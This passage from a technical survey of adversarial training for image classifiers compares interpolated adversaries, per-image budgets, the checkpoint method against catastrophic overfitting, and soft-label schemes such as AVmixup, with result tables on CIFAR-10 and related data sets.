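The full method combines interpolation with a budget schedule, so the table above does not show which of them helps. Ye and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models with and without interpolation under each schedule. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on clean images and under PGD, and the accuracies themselves under AutoAttack.

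| Base method and schedule | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST, constant | +0.13 | +0.08 | 50.68 → 50.90 |
| RST, linear | +0.57 | +0.05 | 50.66 → 50.52 |
| RST, overshooting | +0.77 | +0.32 | 50.85 → 51.21 |
| SRST-AWR, constant | +0.14 | +0.28 | 51.67 → 51.68 |
| SRST-AWR, linear | +1.10 | +0.09 | 51.86 → 51.87 |
| SRST-AWR, overshooting | +1.43 | +0.23 | 51.77 → 52.00 |

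The AutoAttack results do not support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that interpolation consistently improves robustness under all three schedules. With RST and a constant budget, the gain is 0.22 points, while the standard deviation between runs is 0.13 without interpolation and 0.22 with it. With the linear schedule, accuracy falls by 0.14 points. For SRST-AWR, two of the three gains are 0.01 points, equivalent to a single test image.

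The gains in clean accuracy are more convincing, averaging 0.7 points over the six comparisons, compared with 0.1 under AutoAttack. Interpolation also seems to work best with the overshooting schedule. A budget above 8/255 pushes more images far past the boundary, and without interpolation it lowered the clean accuracy of SRST-AWR by one point. Interpolation pulls these images back, which more than recovered the loss and made the model slightly more robust. With all labels available, the full method raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by 2.1 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4.

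### Adjusting each image's budget between epochs

Two years earlier, Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, had used the same margin formula in data-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT). DAAT does not search along a line. It gives each image its own budget and, after each attack, sets the budget for the next epoch:

$$\epsilon_i^{next} = \min\Big(\epsilon,\; \frac{\rho}{d(x_i')}\,\epsilon_i\Big)$$

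If ρ is 0.05 and an attack at 8/255 crosses the decision boundary by 0.2, the next budget is 2/255. If the next attack does not cross, the margin is zero and the formula returns the budget to its cap. The budgets can therefore vary widely, and each is based on the previous epoch's model. Ye and colleagues instead measure the margin on the current model.

The two methods also measure the crossing against different boundaries. Ye and colleagues use the boundary of the model they are training. Yang and Xu use that of a separate classifier trained only on clean images, arguing that the robust model's boundary has already adapted to attacks. However, in their algorithm this classifier takes its input features from the robust model, so its boundary is not fully independent of the robust model's.

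On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, DAAT raised PGD-AT's clean accuracy from 84.66% to 88.31% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.66% to 44.32%. When added to TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 81.98% to 83.55% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.22% to 49.83%. On SVHN, it slightly lowered TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 50.82% to 50.59%.

In the same experiments, plain FAT scored 46.52% under 20-step PGD and 43.28% under AutoAttack. PGD-AT scored about the same under AutoAttack. Stopping the attack early therefore does not by itself cause the collapse seen in customized adversarial training.

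Yang and Xu also tried a cap 1.25 times as large, the same ratio as the default overshoot in Ye and colleagues' schedule. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.89% to 51.72%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.31% to 86.93%. This supports the idea that some images benefit from attacks beyond the usual budget, though Yang and Xu measured robustness only with PGD.

Ye and colleagues compared margin-based interpolation with DAAT by training ResNet-18 on fully labelled CIFAR-10 and taking DAAT's figures from its original paper. Both methods were added to TRADES. Interpolation scored 83.44% on clean images and DAAT scored 83.55%. Interpolation led by 2.1 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.09 points under the stronger AutoAttack, with 49.92% against 49.83%.

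Researchers are still exploring individual budgets. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) sets them by ranking the images in each batch according to the model's confidence.

### Robust overfitting

Weaker attacks on difficult images may also reduce robust overfitting, the late fall in robust accuracy on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this overfitting on four data sets. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT's error under attack fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Keeping the best checkpoint was enough to match the 43.4% error that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. No other remedy, used alone, clearly did better than stopping early.

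*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes the problem to labels that assign full confidence even to attacked images near the decision boundary, which the model can fit only by memorising them. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, explain it through features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help rule out other classes but also raise the score of a wrong class, so the model stops using them late in training, which lowers its loss further.

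Both papers found less overfitting, or none, at small perturbation budgets. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise argues that smaller budgets for hard images reduce overfitting by keeping the model from fitting those images to their labels. Margin-based interpolation also weakens attacks on hard images, so it could reduce overfitting too.

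### The first misclassified point as a substitute for the clean image

Hameed and Buesser's *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* starts from two existing remedies for adversarial overfitting. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. The other perturbs the model's weights to raise the loss on images whose loss is low. Both can reduce clean accuracy relative to the final PGD-AT model.

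To recover clean accuracy at less cost to robustness than a loss on clean images, Hameed and Buesser add a loss on x_b, the first misclassified point on the attack's path. This is where FAT would stop with no extra steps, but here the attack continues and the full adversary stays in the loss. Saving x_b costs one extra forward pass. With temporal ensembling, the loss is

$$CE(p(x_b), y) + w\,\|p(x_b)-z_b\|^2 + CE(p(x'), y) + w\,\|p(x')-z\|^2$$

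where w is the weight of the penalty and z_b is a separate running average for the boundary point. The table gives percentage accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on the test images.

| Training method | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.03 | 48.04 | 42.64 |
| Ensembling | 82.11 | 49.99 | 48.95 |
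| Ensembling, boundary point | 83.99 | 50.17 | 48.80 |
| Ensembling, clean image | 85.62 | 50.09 | 48.81 |
| Both remedies | 81.06 | 50.67 | 50.46 |
| Both remedies, boundary point | 83.71 | 50.38 | 50.30 |
| Both remedies, clean image | 86.17 | 48.13 | 46.84 |

The existing remedies account for nearly all the reduction in overfitting. The boundary point adds two to three percentage points of clean accuracy and barely changes robustness. With ensembling alone, the clean image is the better choice, because it gives 1.6 points more clean accuracy and almost the same robustness. With both remedies, training on the clean image brings overfitting back, and the boundary point gives 3.5 points more robustness at the last checkpoint. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the boundary point's advantage under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint is 0.3 points with ensembling alone and 2.6 with both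 remedies.

On SVHN, ensembling failed with or without the boundary point. With the boundary point, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.37% at the best checkpoint to 39.43% at the last, much as in PGD-AT. Hameed and Buesser explain that the penalty began at epoch 90, when the model was already highly confident on the training images, so the running averages were just as confident. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* used a different, 80-epoch schedule on SVHN, and accuracy with ensembling fell only from 51.44% to 50.61%. The failure therefore seems to come from the training schedule.

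## Intermediate points along a single-step attack

Most of the methods so far use attacks with several steps. The cheaper fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step as large as the whole perturbation budget:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

If the loss were linear in the colour values, this would be the exact worst case. Fast adversarial training, which Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced in 2020, starts from a random point in the box, usually takes a step of 1.25ε and clips the result back to the box. It needs two forward and backward passes per batch, while ten-step PGD-AT needs eleven.

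Single-step adversarial training can fail through *catastrophic overfitting*, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero while accuracy under the single-step attack rises. The risk grows with the perturbation budget. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed at budgets above 5/255 without a random start and above 8/255 with one.

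### What happens in a collapse

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), who also worked on bridged training that year, ran fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255. Robustness to seven-step PGD first fell sharply at epoch 22, began to recover at about epoch 45, and collapsed permanently at about epoch 71. In that epoch, PGD accuracy began falling rapidly after batch 240, while FGSM accuracy rose.

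The average PGD perturbation also became smaller, so PGD was causing errors with changes well inside the box. At its peak, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the image was about 35 times its earlier value, so the gradient was roughly six times as long.

On test images, the collapsed models had 84.5% clean accuracy, 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.1% under 50-step PGD. FGSM therefore corrected roughly two-thirds of the models' mistakes on clean images. A likely reason is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can reveal the label to a model that has learned to recognise the pattern. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model responds to a trigger pattern instead of the image's content.

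### Right at both ends and wrong in between

Kim and colleagues plotted the loss along the FGSM direction and found images that the model classified correctly without a perturbation and at the full perturbation, but incorrectly at a smaller one on the same line. They call this *decision boundary distortion*. To measure it, they define two sets of images. S_N contains those that the model gets right at both ends of the line, and S_D contains those that it gets wrong somewhere in between:

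$$S_D = \{x : f(x + k\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)) \ne y \text{ for some } 0<k<1\}, \qquad d = \frac{|S_D \cap S_N|}{|S_N|}$$

If the model classifies 800 images correctly at both ends of the line and misclassifies 200 of them somewhere in between, the distortion d is 0.25. Images that the model misclassifies at the full perturbation do not count. Kim and colleagues estimated d by testing 100 points on each line.

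In fast adversarial training, distortion appeared at epoch 22, disappeared when robustness recovered and returned with the final collapse. It stayed at zero throughout training with two-step PGD and with seven-step TRADES.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found the same pattern in a network trained with plain FGSM. After the collapse, its accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full perturbation, then rose. The weak region is not always in the same place. In *SORA*, a model trained at 8/255 had low accuracy at 2/255 and high accuracy at 6/255 in one direction, but high accuracy at 2/255 and low accuracy at 6/255 in the opposite direction.

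### The checkpoint algorithm

Kim and colleagues concluded that the fixed length of the perturbation causes the problem, so their algorithm searches along the line for each image:

1. Add random noise to the clean image x, record the model's prediction and compute the gradient.
2. Combine the noise with one gradient step of 10/255 to get the full perturbation δ.
3. Divide δ into c equal parts and run the model at the *checkpoints* x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c and so on up to x + δ.
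4. Choose the checkpoint closest to x that the model gets wrong. If it gets them all right, choose x + δ. If it already got the noisy image in step 1 wrong, choose x itself.
5. Update the weights using the cross-entropy loss at the chosen point.

The published pseudocode would return x + δ/c when every prediction is right, but the text specifies the full perturbation.

The table shows the choice for three images with c = 4. The full perturbation moves one colour value from 100 to 108. The model gets all three noisy images right in step 1.

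| Image | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Right | Right | Right | Right | 108 |
| Not robust | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 106 |
| Distorted | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 104 |

Early in training, the model misclassifies nearly every image, so it trains mostly on clean images. The average perturbation then grows as the model improves, much as it would under a budget schedule. To test whether this growth alone prevents collapse, Kim and colleagues ran fast adversarial training with the same average perturbation in each epoch, applied equally to all images. Training still collapsed, so choosing the perturbation size for each image matters.

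### Robustness and cost

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 and training time on one graphics card, averaged over three runs. GradAlign, a method from 2020, penalises differences in gradient direction between nearby points.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| GradAlign | 83.9 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 13.6 |
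| Checkpoints, c = 2 | 86.8 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 3.5 |
| Checkpoints, c = 3 | 87.7 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| Checkpoints, c = 4 | 87.8 | 33.7 | 32.2 | 4.4 |
| PGD-AT, 2 steps | 86.6 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| PGD-AT, 7 steps | 84.4 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |
| TRADES, 7 steps | 85.3 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 15.1 |

The checkpoints prevent the collapse and give the highest clean accuracy, but the resulting models are about seven points less robust than those from seven-step PGD-AT. Two-step PGD-AT takes only six minutes longer than four checkpoints and scores 2.6 points higher under AutoAttack, though results for both methods varied by more than two points between runs.

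The checkpoint algorithm uses c + 4 forward or backward passes per update, and two-step PGD-AT uses six. If every pass takes the same time, the two should be equally fast at c = 2. In practice, the checkpoint passes take less time than this count suggests because they need no gradients, so the program does not have to store the network's intermediate results.

The checkpoint models reached nearly 100% accuracy under seven-step PGD on their training images. Kim and colleagues present this as evidence that models trained with single-step attacks can resist multi-step ones. But accuracy on attacked test images was about 33%, so most of that robustness did not carry over to new images.

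On Tiny ImageNet, three checkpoints again prevented the collapse. The model scored 49.6% on clean images and 7.8% under 50-step PGD, compared with 46.3% and 10.3% for two-step PGD-AT.

### When the intermediate point is the harder one

In multi-step training, a point partway to the PGD adversary is normally easier to classify than the adversary itself. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting* that the loss of multi-step-trained models is close to linear around each image, so it keeps rising in the direction of the attack. Single-step training can destroy this linearity, and an intermediate point can then have a higher loss than the end point.

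For the non-robust image in the table, the checkpoint algorithm trains on a weaker attack than the full perturbation, much as friendly adversarial training does. For the distorted image, it trains on a stronger attack, because the model already classifies the fully perturbed image correctly.

A method that assumes the loss rises steadily with distance from the clean input could miss an intermediate image that the model misclassifies. Margin-based interpolation, for example, starts its bisection at the midpoint. If the model classifies the midpoint correctly, the method never tests points closer to the clean input, so it would miss an error at 20% of the distance.

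The split robustness loss can detect some of these weak points. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9 at both ends and 0.3 at the midpoint. The TRADES robustness loss is zero because the outputs at the two ends match, but the split loss is 1.83. These outputs violate the monotonicity condition under which the split lowers the loss, but the higher loss is useful here because it penalises a real weakness.

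Multi-step training showed no distortion, which suggests that the assumption is usually safe there. However, Kim and colleagues measured distortion only along the FGSM direction, not on the line to the PGD adversary. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) also found in *Make Some Noise* that two-step PGD-AT collapses at larger budgets. Anyone who uses interpolated adversaries with very few attack steps or a large budget should therefore test several points along the line.

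### Whether distortion causes the collapse

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, distortion and the loss of robustness began in the same epoch, so the result does not show which came first. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed a collapse batch by batch. PGD accuracy fell to zero between batches 140 and 392, while accuracy rose at all three tested lengths along the FGSM direction. The weak region near 20% appeared only after batch 392, so distortion followed the collapse in that run. Testing checkpoints along the line would probably have revealed nothing wrong while robustness was disappearing.

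They also trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves each image just past it. Perturbation length therefore varies between images, but training still collapsed at 8/255, so a collapse doesn't require a fixed length. The perturbations became too short to be useful, but no new boundary appeared along the line.

The attack's direction also changes. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Searching along the FGSM line cannot find a weakness in another direction, which counts against Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation's length is the only problem.

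The checkpoint algorithm may work partly by keeping perturbations small on images the model cannot yet handle. With c = 2, its only interior checkpoint is halfway along the line, far from the weakest point Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found, yet the algorithm still prevented the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) offers some support for this explanation. As the step size increased in its experiments, training collapsed first on images with large gradients, so shorter steps on those images should help.

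*SORA* draws a separate random step for each colour value, without searching for mistakes. Each step lies between zero and a limit that depends on how much the loss curves. If the loss followed a parabola and its slope at the attacked point were a fraction v of its slope at the start, it would peak at 1/(1 − v) times the step taken. *SORA* keeps a running average of v and multiplies a base step by 1/(1 − v) to set the next limit, up to a maximum. Strong curvature therefore leads to smaller steps. Both slopes come from gradients that training already computes, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

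### Comparisons with later methods

De Jorge and colleagues tuned the checkpoint method separately for each data set and budget, but training still collapsed in some settings. Their alternative, N-FGSM, needs less computation. It adds random noise of up to twice the budget, takes one FGSM step and does not clip the result. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had also found that removing the clipping raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 43.57% to 47.56%. Both remedies allow larger perturbations, so training on shorter ones is not the only way to prevent a collapse.

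*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) lists AutoAttack accuracies of 32.2% for the checkpoint method, 44.1% for GradAlign and 45.8% for the best version of its own method. The checkpoint result may not come from an independent run, since the clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracies all match Kim and colleagues' results for c = 4. GradAlign scored 13 points higher after 30 epochs in this paper than after 200 epochs in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so the checkpoint method's lead over GradAlign in their paper probably depended on the training schedule.

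*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares the methods more fairly, using the same network and 100-epoch schedule for each. All the methods in its table also use averaged weights and softened labels. LIET (2025) removes label information during training.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 84.80 | 51.46 | 38.33 | 2,121 |
| Fast adversarial training | 77.66 | 48.27 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
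| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.07 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 55.97 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| PGD-AT, averaged weights | 82.36 | 54.17 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

Only two of the benchmark's 21 methods scored lower than the checkpoint method under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it had the highest clean accuracy, but its AutoAttack score was about eight points below that of PGD-AT with averaged weights.

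The 13-point drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is similar to MMA's 12-point drop, and MMA also trains on points that barely fool the model. Weak training points are a plausible cause, but the training recipe must matter too, because the drop was only 1.5 points in Kim and colleagues' own experiment.

### Explanations from 2026

Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely changes the training loss. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness to PGD. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Combined with a loss that also compares clean and attacked outputs, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as PGD-AT with averaged weights, in about half the time. The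 reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traces the collapse to rapid growth of the *mixed Hessian*. This matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to one weight and one input value. It determines how a small weight update Δθ changes the gradient that the attack uses:

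$$\nabla_x L(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx \nabla_x L(\theta) + (\nabla_\theta\nabla_x L)\,\Delta\theta$$

When the matrix is large, a small update can reverse many of the gradient's signs. FGSM uses only those signs, so its direction can change abruptly from one batch to the next. This would fit Pan's finding that the attack's direction changes before robustness falls. Liu and colleagues' bound on gradient jumps contains the product 2εL_θx, where the constant L_θx limits the same matrix. The factor of ε may help explain why larger budgets make a collapse more likely.

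The ICML paper adds a regulariser based on the KL divergence to stabilise training. With it, single-step training consistently matched or exceeded the robustness of multi-step training. Adding the regulariser to multi-step training also improved robustness, so controlling the mixed Hessian is useful even when the attack has not collapsed.

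## What the model should output at an intermediate point

A method that computes cross-entropy on an intermediate image has to give that image a label. Friendly adversarial training and the checkpoint algorithm reuse the clean image's label. Other methods lower the label's confidence the farther the image is from the clean one, or set no label and make the class scores change evenly along the line. FAIT and bridged training need no label for the intermediate image, because the split robustness loss only compares outputs with each other.

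### Keeping the true label

A perturbation of 8/255 rarely changes what an image shows, and a point halfway to the PGD adversary is perturbed even less. If the correct label is "cat" at both ends of the line, it should also be "cat" in between.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, object that the perturbation distorts the true distribution of labels, so an attacked image that keeps its clean label is slightly mislabelled. They link this label noise to robust overfitting. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, found a similar problem with rotated, sheared and recoloured CIFAR-100 images. Clean accuracy fell as the distortions grew if the labels kept full confidence, but adjusting the confidence avoided the drop. The comparison with attacks is loose, because a strong shear can make an image unrecognisable and a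 change of 8/255 usually can't.

There is a better argument for softer labels, which is that the model is often wrong on attacked images and its confidence should reflect that. AutoLabel, the method of Qin and colleagues, attacks held-out images at the same budget as the training images and updates the label after each epoch:

$$c \leftarrow c - \kappa \cdot ECE \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{confidence} - \mathrm{accuracy})$$

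Here c is the true class's probability in the label, κ is a step size and ECE is the expected calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. An overconfident model gets softer labels, but c never falls below the held-out accuracy. If the model classifies half of the attacked images correctly, c can fall to 0.5, even if every image is clear to a person.

### Adversarial Vertex Mixup

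Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, tie the label to the distance directly. Their method, AVmixup, first extends the perturbation past the PGD adversary x′ to an *adversarial vertex*:

$$x_{av} = x + \gamma\,(x' - x), \qquad \gamma \ge 1$$

It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and mixes the images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\hat{x} = (1-u)\,x + u\,x_{av}, \qquad \hat{y} = (1-u)\,\phi(y,a) + u\,\phi(y,b)$$

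The function φ(y, a) assigns probability a to the true class and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The only loss term is the cross-entropy between the model's output on the mixed image and the mixed label.

The usual settings are γ = 2, a = 1 and b = 0.1. With ten classes, the label at the vertex is then uniform, because the true class gets 0.1 and each of the other nine gets 0.9/9 = 0.1. The table shows one colour value that the attack moves from 100 to 108.

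| u | Colour value | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 104 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 (PGD adversary) | 108 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 112 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| 1 (vertex) | 116 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only half of the training points are interpolated adversaries. The others lie beyond x′, usually outside the perturbation budget. The true class has the highest label probability at every point before the vertex, so a model that fitted these labels perfectly would still classify x′ correctly, with an output margin of 0.5.

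The extension beyond the budget greatly affects accuracy under attack. With γ = 1 and the same label settings, the label is already uniform at x′, so training does not favor the true class there. In a sensitivity test on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 7.43% with γ = 1 and 53.19% with γ = 2. It was 62.67% in the main experiment, with what appear to be the same settings as the γ = 2 test, so other factors also affect the method's results.

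### Adversarial feature overfitting

Lee and colleagues motivate soft labels with a model in which the label y is 1 or −1 and each input has d + 1 numerical features. One feature is robust, with mean y and a small variance σ_A². The other d features are non-robust. Each has mean ηy, where η is small, and a much larger variance σ_B².

The training set is too small to represent all the features accurately. By assumption, c of the non-robust features look identical to the robust one in the training set, but are as noisy as the other non-robust features on new data. The classifier is linear, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and it gives equal weights to features that look the same in training.

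On the training sample, the weights that minimise the variance of the classifier's score put almost nothing on the d − c features that look noisy. Adversarial training also pushes those weights towards zero. On the true distribution, however, the variance is lowest when each of these features has a weight of

$$w_B = \frac{c}{cd + 2c + 1}$$

With d = 10 and c = 4, this is 4/49 each, so the six noisy-looking features together should get about half of the total weight. The features that look reliable are mostly noisy too, and spreading the weight averages out more of the noise. Lee and colleagues call the drift towards zero *adversarial feature overfitting*.

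Error depends on the mean score as well as the variance, so lower variance doesn't guarantee lower error. In the same example, suppose η = 0.1 and an attacker can shift every feature by 0.15. With zero weight on the noisy-looking features, the average score on the correct side is 0.13 after the attack, and its standard deviation is about 0.40σ_B. With the minimum-variance weights, the average drops to 0.04 but the standard deviation drops only to 0.29σ_B, so the classifier makes more errors. The theorem that connects low variance to robustness assumes fixed class means, but here they change.

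The model also contains no soft labels, so it isn't evidence that they solve the problem. That evidence comes from training curves on CIFAR-10, where PGD-AT's accuracy under attack began to fall about halfway through training while AVmixup's kept rising.

### Reported results for AVmixup

The table cells give clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD, in per cent. The label-smoothing models train on ordinary PGD adversaries, with a target probability of 0.8 for the true class.

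| Data set | PGD-AT | Label smoothing | AVmixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.88 / 46.34 | 87.28 / 50.87 | 93.24 / 58.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.29 / 25.17 | 62.10 / 28.81 | 74.81 / 38.49 |
| SVHN | 92.40 / 58.22 | 92.15 / 59.75 | 95.59 / 61.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.67 / 13.14 | 42.89 / 15.43 | 54.27 / 20.31 |

These gains are much smaller under 20 steps of the C&W attack. AVmixup's lead over PGD-AT falls from 11.9 points to 6.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 13.3 points to 0.5 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, plain label smoothing also does better than AVmixup, with 26.15% against 23.46%.

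The settings may partly explain the difference between the data sets. Setting b = 0.1 makes the vertex label uniform when there are 10 classes, but with 100 classes the label still makes the true class eleven times as likely as any other.

Lee and colleagues warn that AVmixup may not withstand attacks other than the one used in training. They attribute this to linear interpolation, which overfits the model to the kind of image it trains on. They argue that gradient masking does not explain the model's robustness, since attacks made for other models did less damage than direct ones. That result rules out one symptom of gradient masking, but a better direct attack could still exist.

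Soft labels may also cause PGD to miss mistakes. Suppose one permitted image gives the true class a probability of 0.12 and each of the other nine just under 0.10. The prediction is right, but the cross-entropy is 2.12. Another image gives the true class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first image and miss the mistake. A model that learns to become unsure in the direction of the attack produces many cases like the first image. C&W instead targets the difference between the true class's score and the highest wrong score, which determines whether the prediction is wrong.

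### Later tests of AVmixup

In *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training* (2023), Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues retrained AVmixup and got even better results on CIFAR-10, with 94.81% clean accuracy and 65.01% under 20-step PGD. Although they adapted the official code, they could not reproduce the CIFAR-100 result, reaching 27.05% under PGD instead of 38.49%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also dropped sharply once the attack's budget exceeded 8/255, which is surprising for a method that trains on points beyond the budget.

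The same paper separates the effect of the training points from the effect of their labels. The cells again show clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The softened labels are smoothed by a random amount.

| Training images | True label | Softened label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversaries | 85.83 / 50.80 | 86.33 / 54.78 |
| Random points between clean and attacked | 89.60 / 44.70 | 93.97 / 60.96 |

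Moving to weaker points raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness, as expected, when the model trains on the true label, and improves both when the labels are softened. But PGD is the attack that soft labels are most likely to mislead, and this comparison doesn't include C&W results. The method Adachi and colleagues propose, which mixes two partly perturbed copies of each image and also softens labels, scored 80.66% under PGD and 56.90% under C&W.

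Neither Lee and colleagues nor Adachi and colleagues report AutoAttack results. As the nearest substitute, *AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) lists each model's accuracy under the most damaging of several attacks that have full access to the model.

| Data set | PGD-AT | TRADES | AVmixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.64 | 55.32 | 46.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.42 | 28.51 | 27.35 |
| SVHN | 22.63 | 36.72 | 46.17 |
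| Tiny ImageNet | 20.79 | 20.96 | 26.91 |

On CIFAR-10, AVmixup's 12-point lead over PGD-AT becomes a 5-point deficit. AVmixup leads on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, but the SVHN baseline looks weak because Lee and colleagues measured 58.22% for PGD-AT under PGD there. Customized adversarial training, which also softens its labels, lost most of its robustness under AutoAttack, so AVmixup's PGD scores may also overstate its robustness.

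### Softening the label to uniform inside the budget

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, soften the label much faster. For a perturbation δ and K classes, their label is

$$\tilde{y} = \omega\, y + (1-\omega)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \omega = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

where y puts all its probability on the true class. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the true class gets 0.15 at a quarter of the budget and 0.101 at half of it, where AVmixup's label still gives it 0.775. At the edge of the budget the label is uniform.

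A model trained this way is meant to give attacked images such low confidence that the user can reject them, rather than to classify them correctly. Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the model keeps at least 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. Half of each training batch is clean, which keeps confidence high on ordinary images. During training, the attack maximises the probability of a wrong class, because a low-confidence mistake would be rejected.

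The label is uniform at the edge of the budget because a uniform output is safer to extrapolate outside the budget. A model that is confident right up to the edge has not learned a sensible output beyond it, and slightly larger attacks often succeed. Stutz and colleagues also construct a case with two points from different classes exactly ε apart. If 30% of the data sits at one point, a PGD-AT model must misclassify at least 30% even without an attack, because each point's box contains the other. Their method can classify both clean points correctly, since it doesn't require a confident prediction at the edge.

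Its results are not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, which counts every prediction, even those made with low confidence. If the model cannot reject inputs, using a uniform label inside the budget sacrifices accuracy on attacked images, as AVmixup's 7.43% at γ = 1 showed. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) describes another variant that chooses points from a region between the first and last adversarial examples and softens their labels according to their distance from the original.

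### Making the scores change evenly

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, propose Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), which sets no label at the intermediate point. They started by measuring the mean squared difference between a model's class scores on the clean and attacked versions of each test image, using a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. The scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. In a model trained on clean images, the opposite was true. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

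They conclude from this that PGD-AT learns its failure cases too well. They argue that the model treats the perturbation as noise and ignores it, so the perturbation no longer helps place the decision boundary correctly.

A simpler explanation is that attacks tend to succeed where the true class had only a small lead, even if the scores move less. If the true class leads by 5 on one image and by 0.5 on another, a change of 3 leaves the first prediction intact and a change of 1 overturns the second. Wang and Liu also sort images only by the prediction after the attack, so their failure cases include images the model misclassified before the attack. The measurement is a good reason to look at where the boundary lies, but it doesn't show that the model has learned these images too well.

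Their objective, *robust perception*, is that the model's internal response h should change in proportion to the perturbation:

$$\|h(x+\alpha\Delta) - h(x)\| = \alpha\,\|h(x') - h(x)\| \quad \text{for all } 0 \le \alpha \le 1, \qquad \Delta = x' - x$$

In practice h is the vector of class scores z, and training checks a single point, x\* = x + αΔ. Added to PGD-AT, the loss becomes

$$CE(p(x'), y) + \lambda\, MSE\Big(\frac{z(x^*) - z(x)}{\alpha},\; \frac{z(x') - z(x^*)}{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

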